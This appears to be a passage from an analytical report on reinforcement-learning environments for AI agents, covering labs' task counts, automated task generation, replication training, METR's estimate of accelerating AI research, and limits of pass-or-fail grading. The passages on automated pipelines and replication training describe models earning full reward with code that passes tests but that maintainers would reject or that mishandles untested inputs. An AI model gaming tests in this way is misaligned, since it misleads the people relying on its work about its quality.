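Some developers publish task counts that can be compared with the 6.6 million in the example above. DeepSeek used about 85,000 tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2*: 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 tasks in which the model solves problems by running code, and 4,417 general-agent tasks. The general-agent count excludes tasks that DeepSeek removed because its model failed all 100 attempts.

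Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tasks, 320,000 in total. A note in the bibliography of *ClawEnvKit* (2026) puts the number of environments for MiniMax's M2.5 model at more than 200,000. This figure is second-hand and doesn't show how many tasks each environment contained.

The largest count comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an automated system that turned GitHub pull requests into 807,693 coding environments. The team used the collection for reinforcement learning and for "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, so the collection supplied at most 807,693 RL tasks.

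The table converts these counts into task-time. The one-hour and eight-hour lengths are assumptions, and many GitHub fixes and search questions would take a person less than an hour.

| Source | Count | Task-time at 1 hour each | Task-time at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5*, software repair only | over 10,000 environments | 1 year | 9 years |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 85,267 tasks | 10 years | 78 years |
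| MiniMax M2.5, from *ClawEnvKit* | over 200,000 environments | 23 years | 180 years |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | 320,000 tasks | 37 years | 290 years |
| *SWE-Universe* | 807,693 environments | 92 years | 740 years |

Even on the generous assumption, the largest collection has about an eighth of 6,000 years. This is consistent with Mechanize's estimate, which is for a lab that spends as much on reinforcement learning as a frontier lab spends on pretraining. DeepSeek put its post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of its pretraining cost. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel believed that Qwen was at around 5% and that Google had been below 5% when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lab using a tenth of Mechanize's compute target would need 600 years, and DeepSeek's and Qwen's pretraining runs were probably smaller than the ones Mechanize had in mind.

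Much larger figures often count copies running in parallel, which doesn't show how many distinct tasks a lab has. Xiaomi ran more than 10,000 containers at once for MiMo-V2-Flash, enough for about 625 tasks at a time with 16 attempts per task. Kourabi and Patel report a capacity of over 10,000 simultaneous instances for Moonshot's Kimi models. DeepSeek's demand during V4.1 training reached "millions of concurrent sandbox instances". One million instances would be enough for 62,500 tasks with 16 attempts each, and the next million could run the same tasks again.

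Attempting each of the 6.6 million tasks in the example 16 times would produce about 105 million rollouts. Reflection has already reported a run of more than 100 million rollouts, but a lab can reach that number with far fewer tasks by going through them repeatedly or making more attempts at each.

None of the counts in the table comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose purchases account for most of the reported prices. The counts show that a lab can assemble hundreds of thousands of tasks without paying market prices. At $200 per task, Alibaba's collection would have cost more than $160 million, but its system built the environments automatically from public code. A lab with a billion-dollar budget presumably wants tasks that such a system can't produce.

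## Whether a shortage of environments holds agents back

Automated systems have already built hundreds of thousands of coding tasks, so any shortage must be of good environments. Barber and Denain argue that adding RL compute without varied, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it, and they call creating such tasks a key bottleneck. Their interviewees mostly blame the difficulty of managing the work. One founder said experts aren't that hard to find, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". A neolab researcher worried about contractors who hand the work to a language model. According to Çelebi's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), Sherwin Wu of OpenAI, which buys environments, noted a shortage of startups able to keep up with the top labs' changing needs.

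People who call environments a bottleneck may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that training a model in more environments makes it more capable. A stronger claim is that environments are the scarcest input, so a lab would gain more from spending another dollar on them than on chips or researchers. The strongest is that better environments would make AI progress faster than its past trend. Startups that can't keep up with orders are good evidence that labs find environments useful. But labs want more chips too, so unfilled orders don't show which is scarcer.

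### What a model gains from more environments

The cleanest published test is in *RLVE* (2025), which uses programs that generate reasoning problems and check the answers as environments. The researchers trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the set-up otherwise the same, and tested them on 50 environments outside all the collections. Every model did better on these unfamiliar environments with each larger training collection. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so what the models trained on just one lacked was variety.

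*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compares two versions of a small Llama model, one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and the other on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments. Each environment exercised a different skill, such as working out a program's output or finding inputs that break it. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests, which neither version had practised, and was more likely to solve a contest problem at least once in ten attempts. Variety may not explain all of the improvement, because the two versions differed in both the number of environments and the origin of the problems.

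*EnvFactory* (2026) is closer to office work, since its models learn to use software tools over several steps. Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained on 50, 75 or 85 environments, and all improved with each increase. *EnvFactory* reports diminishing returns because the gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first gain could be larger even if every environment helped equally.

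Surveys of many such experiments provide better evidence of diminishing returns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that gains are log-linear in the number of environments, so each doubling adds about the same improvement. Going from 100 to 200 environments would then help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but at $20,000 per copied website, the first step would cost $2 million and the second $20 million. The survey adds that gains level off quickly if the new environments resemble the old ones. According to *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), even varied additions become less valuable as they accumulate.

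What counts as variety affects what a lab should buy. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that training on more tasks in the same environment mainly makes a model better under one set of rules, while training in new environments teaches it to adapt when the rules change. On this view, another thousand tasks in a copy of Slack can't replace a copy of a different program. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. If that works, a lab could get some more variety from environments it already owns.

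### Turning existing software into tasks

The scarcity of environments depends on how cheaply labs can make varied ones. The largest source of material is software that people have already written. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, an automated system, extracted 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests. It takes pull requests from 30,000 projects whose licences permit reuse and keeps those that maintainers accepted, that describe the problem well enough, and that add or change tests. A language model reads each project's installation files and writes a setup recipe that specifies the Python version, other required software and test commands. The system then runs the tests before and after the human fix to confirm that the fix makes the failing ones pass and breaks nothing else.

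A system called SWE-smith doesn't need a past bug for every task. It installs the latest version of a project and plants new bugs in four ways:

- A language model introduces a subtle error into a working function.
- A program makes mechanical changes, such as swapping the two branches of an if/else statement or deleting a loop.
- A language model undoes a real pull request in the current code.
- The system combines several single-function bugs into a harder task that spans several files.

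SWE-smith keeps a bug if it breaks at least one existing test. One working installation of a project can supply many tasks. Kourabi and Patel think frontier labs probably take realistic bugs from the history of private code and plant others to get more bugs and cover more of the code.

Bug repairs are short, however, and Barnett and colleagues wanted tasks that could occupy a person for a month. Their proposal, *replication training*, has four steps:

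1. The builder chooses an existing program as the reference, such as a command-line tool that encrypts files.
2. The builder supplies a detailed specification of what the program should do.
3. The model writes its own version from the specification.
4. The grader compares the behaviour of the two programs and accepts the model's version only if it matches the original.

Replication tasks are attractive because software, like the text used for pretraining, is abundant on the internet, and a model's copy of a program can be checked against the original. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with small tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games. A long replication task would reward a model for reading instructions closely, noticing its earlier mistakes and continuing until the work is finished.

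Barnett and colleagues also admit several limits. Someone still has to write thorough tests, which takes substantial engineering. If the tests miss an unusual input, a model can pass with a program that mishandles it. The work is also somewhat artificial, because programmers rarely need an exact copy of a program, although moving one to a new system or rewriting an old one comes close. They doubt that a model trained this way would learn high-level management or planning outside software.

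*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to research, using 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. A language model found the figures that report results and removed one to create each task, and the researchers inspected every task by hand. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a graphics chip to reproduce the missing figure. There is seldom enough time for the full experiment, so the agent also has to work out a faithful smaller version.

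One language model writes a list of criteria for each task and another inspects the agent's code and results, because a program can't grade the agent's work by checking for an exact match. The second model separately scores how closely the figure matches, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it acted honestly. The researchers compared these judgements with 117 rankings by 20 people who had PhDs or were working towards them.

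Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, was trained on 242 of the tasks. According to the automated judge, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks from machine-learning papers and on 60% of held-out tasks from papers on AI for science. Faraday has GPT-5.5 write code for it, so it did not beat the two much larger models unaided. But the same starting model did worse with the same help and without the extra training. A few hundred good tasks can therefore be enough for a narrow skill. At the usual market price of $200 to $2,000 each, 242 tasks would cost between $48,000 and $484,000.

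### Models as builders

Erdil and colleagues warned that generated tasks would be less varied than hand-made ones and would give the model less useful feedback. They expected labs to rely instead on full-time experts who spend months learning a subject. Automated pipelines use whatever tests a project already has, so a model trained on those tests alone gets full reward for code that passes them, even if the project's maintainers would reject it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

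Even so, models already do much of the work of building environments. DeepSeek has agents that design, test and repair coding tasks, and Falck and colleagues used one company's model to prepare their tasks and another's to write the grading criteria. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system called AWM that has generated more than 1,000 environments. Each one stores its data in a database, so a grader can check exactly what the agent changed. Training in these environments improved results on benchmarks unlike the training material, which suggests that generated environments can be varied enough to teach general skills.

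Models or simple programs can also keep existing environments useful for longer. The environments in *RLVE* automatically become harder once the model gets more than 90% of answers right. *EnvHarness* (2026), from Google and two American universities, describes software that wraps an existing environment and adapts it to a particular agent's weaknesses without changing the environment's code. A lab with such tools has less need to replace its environments as its models improve.

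The remaining shortage may be mostly of graders. A neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a task's tests even though some are much better designed than others. Office work often has no tests at all. If a lab has to pay an expert to define a good slide deck or legal memo, cheaper replicas of PowerPoint and Word won't save it much.

### Faster progress or the same trend

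Greenblatt argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that further improvements in environments would help keep progress on its trend. He disagreed with people who, in September 2025, expected capabilities to jump once labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them, and progress would slow without the next one.

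Labs might have neglected environments until recently, in which case environments would have contributed little to the past trend. Greenblatt replied that when a lab moves people and money to environments, it takes them from other work that was probably almost as useful. One commenter doubted this because labs are short of people and of ways to test ideas, so they may well leave good opportunities unused. The disagreement is about how efficiently labs divide their effort, which outsiders have little evidence on.

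Greenblatt also saw no reason to expect a sudden change when models become able to build environments on their own. He argued that they will help people build mediocre ones before they can build good ones alone, so the effect should grow gradually. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments. To do the same, models would need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80% reliability, which he expected in about three years. He accepted that models making their own training material could eventually speed up progress, but he didn't expect much effect on the overall pace.

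Progress has since become faster than Greenblatt expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. The speed-up is 1.9 times on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

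His forecast of the pace was too low, but his argument about environments may still be right. METR's rough guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which leaves about 20% for everything else, including better environments built by people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, soon after Anthropic discussed its billion-dollar budget, but many other things were changing at the time.

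AI's help with research could include building environments. METR gives no separate figures for each stage of training, so its 80% can't be divided among environments, better algorithms and faster experiments. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

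*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If labs depended on a slow supply of hand-made environments, that supply should have been one of the first limits to appear. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

A simple model shows how much a scarce input would matter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments contribute equally to the discovery of better training methods:

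rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If compute grows no faster than before, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. If hand-built environments were a third input of equal weight, and AI couldn't speed up their production, it would take 8 to 27 times the labour. Informal polls in which some Anthropic staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times aren't good evidence for a third input, even though 12 is above the first range and inside the second. Cotra thinks the labour required rises as the easier discoveries run out, and may already be about 10 times in her two-input model. METR also gave the staff's answers little weight.

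Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark with a set-up that labs had not focused on in recent RL training, though there was little earlier data for comparison. METR's estimate also covers tasks with clear answers. Both results fit the view that environments speed up progress on the skills they train and have less effect on other skills.

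### What more environments would not fix

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the underlying problem is how little a model can learn from each attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he writes that a model in pretraining can learn up to 16 bits from each token at first and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, it can learn at most one bit from a whole attempt, or rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 bits per token for a rollout of a million. Ord puts reinforcement learning's overall disadvantage at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

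The one-bit maximum applies only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of *p*, the expected information from one attempt is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

At the 2% pass rate that some buyers accept, a pass-or-fail result provides about 0.14 bits of information. Agents therefore learn less per unit of compute from the longer, harder tasks that labs increasingly want, even when the tasks are well built.

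Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Graders that give partial credit can also provide more than one bit. For example, Falck and colleagues' judge scores five aspects of the work and estimates how much each of the agent's turns contributed to the result. Better graders could ease the problem Ord describes, but extra tasks with pass-or-fail graders would not.

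Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and investor in Prime Intellect, is optimistic about environments but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically" as the training method, Çelebi reports. If he is right, labs may eventually find a better way to train agents in the same simulated workplaces. The environments would then keep much of their value, although tasks chosen for their pass rates might not.

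Another objection is that needing so many environments is a sign of weakness, because a model that needs special practice for each program may not be learning a general skill. A new employee can learn a company's expense system in an afternoon, without hundreds of graded attempts in a replica. Ord cites DeepMind's game-playing agents as a precedent, since training them on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. He suspects that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the areas labs choose to train, but much less breadth than pretraining did.

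Barnett and colleagues accept that current reinforcement learning generalises poorly, but they expect training on thousands of varied environments to remove most of the need to train agents separately for each job. Before GPT-3, developers had to train language models this way too, until much larger and more varied pretraining made it mostly unnecessary. The two sides disagree about whether skills transfer more widely as the number of environments grows. *RLVE* found that they do among reasoning puzzles, and Faraday's training on machine-learning papers carried over to other sciences, though both results involve fairly closely related tasks. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, the easiest to make, don't transfer as well to other skills.

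A harder test is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without giving it instructions or goals. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with 30.2% and solved five tasks that no earlier model had solved. Models are getting better at environments they have not practised in, but Opus 5 was still far from mastering them.
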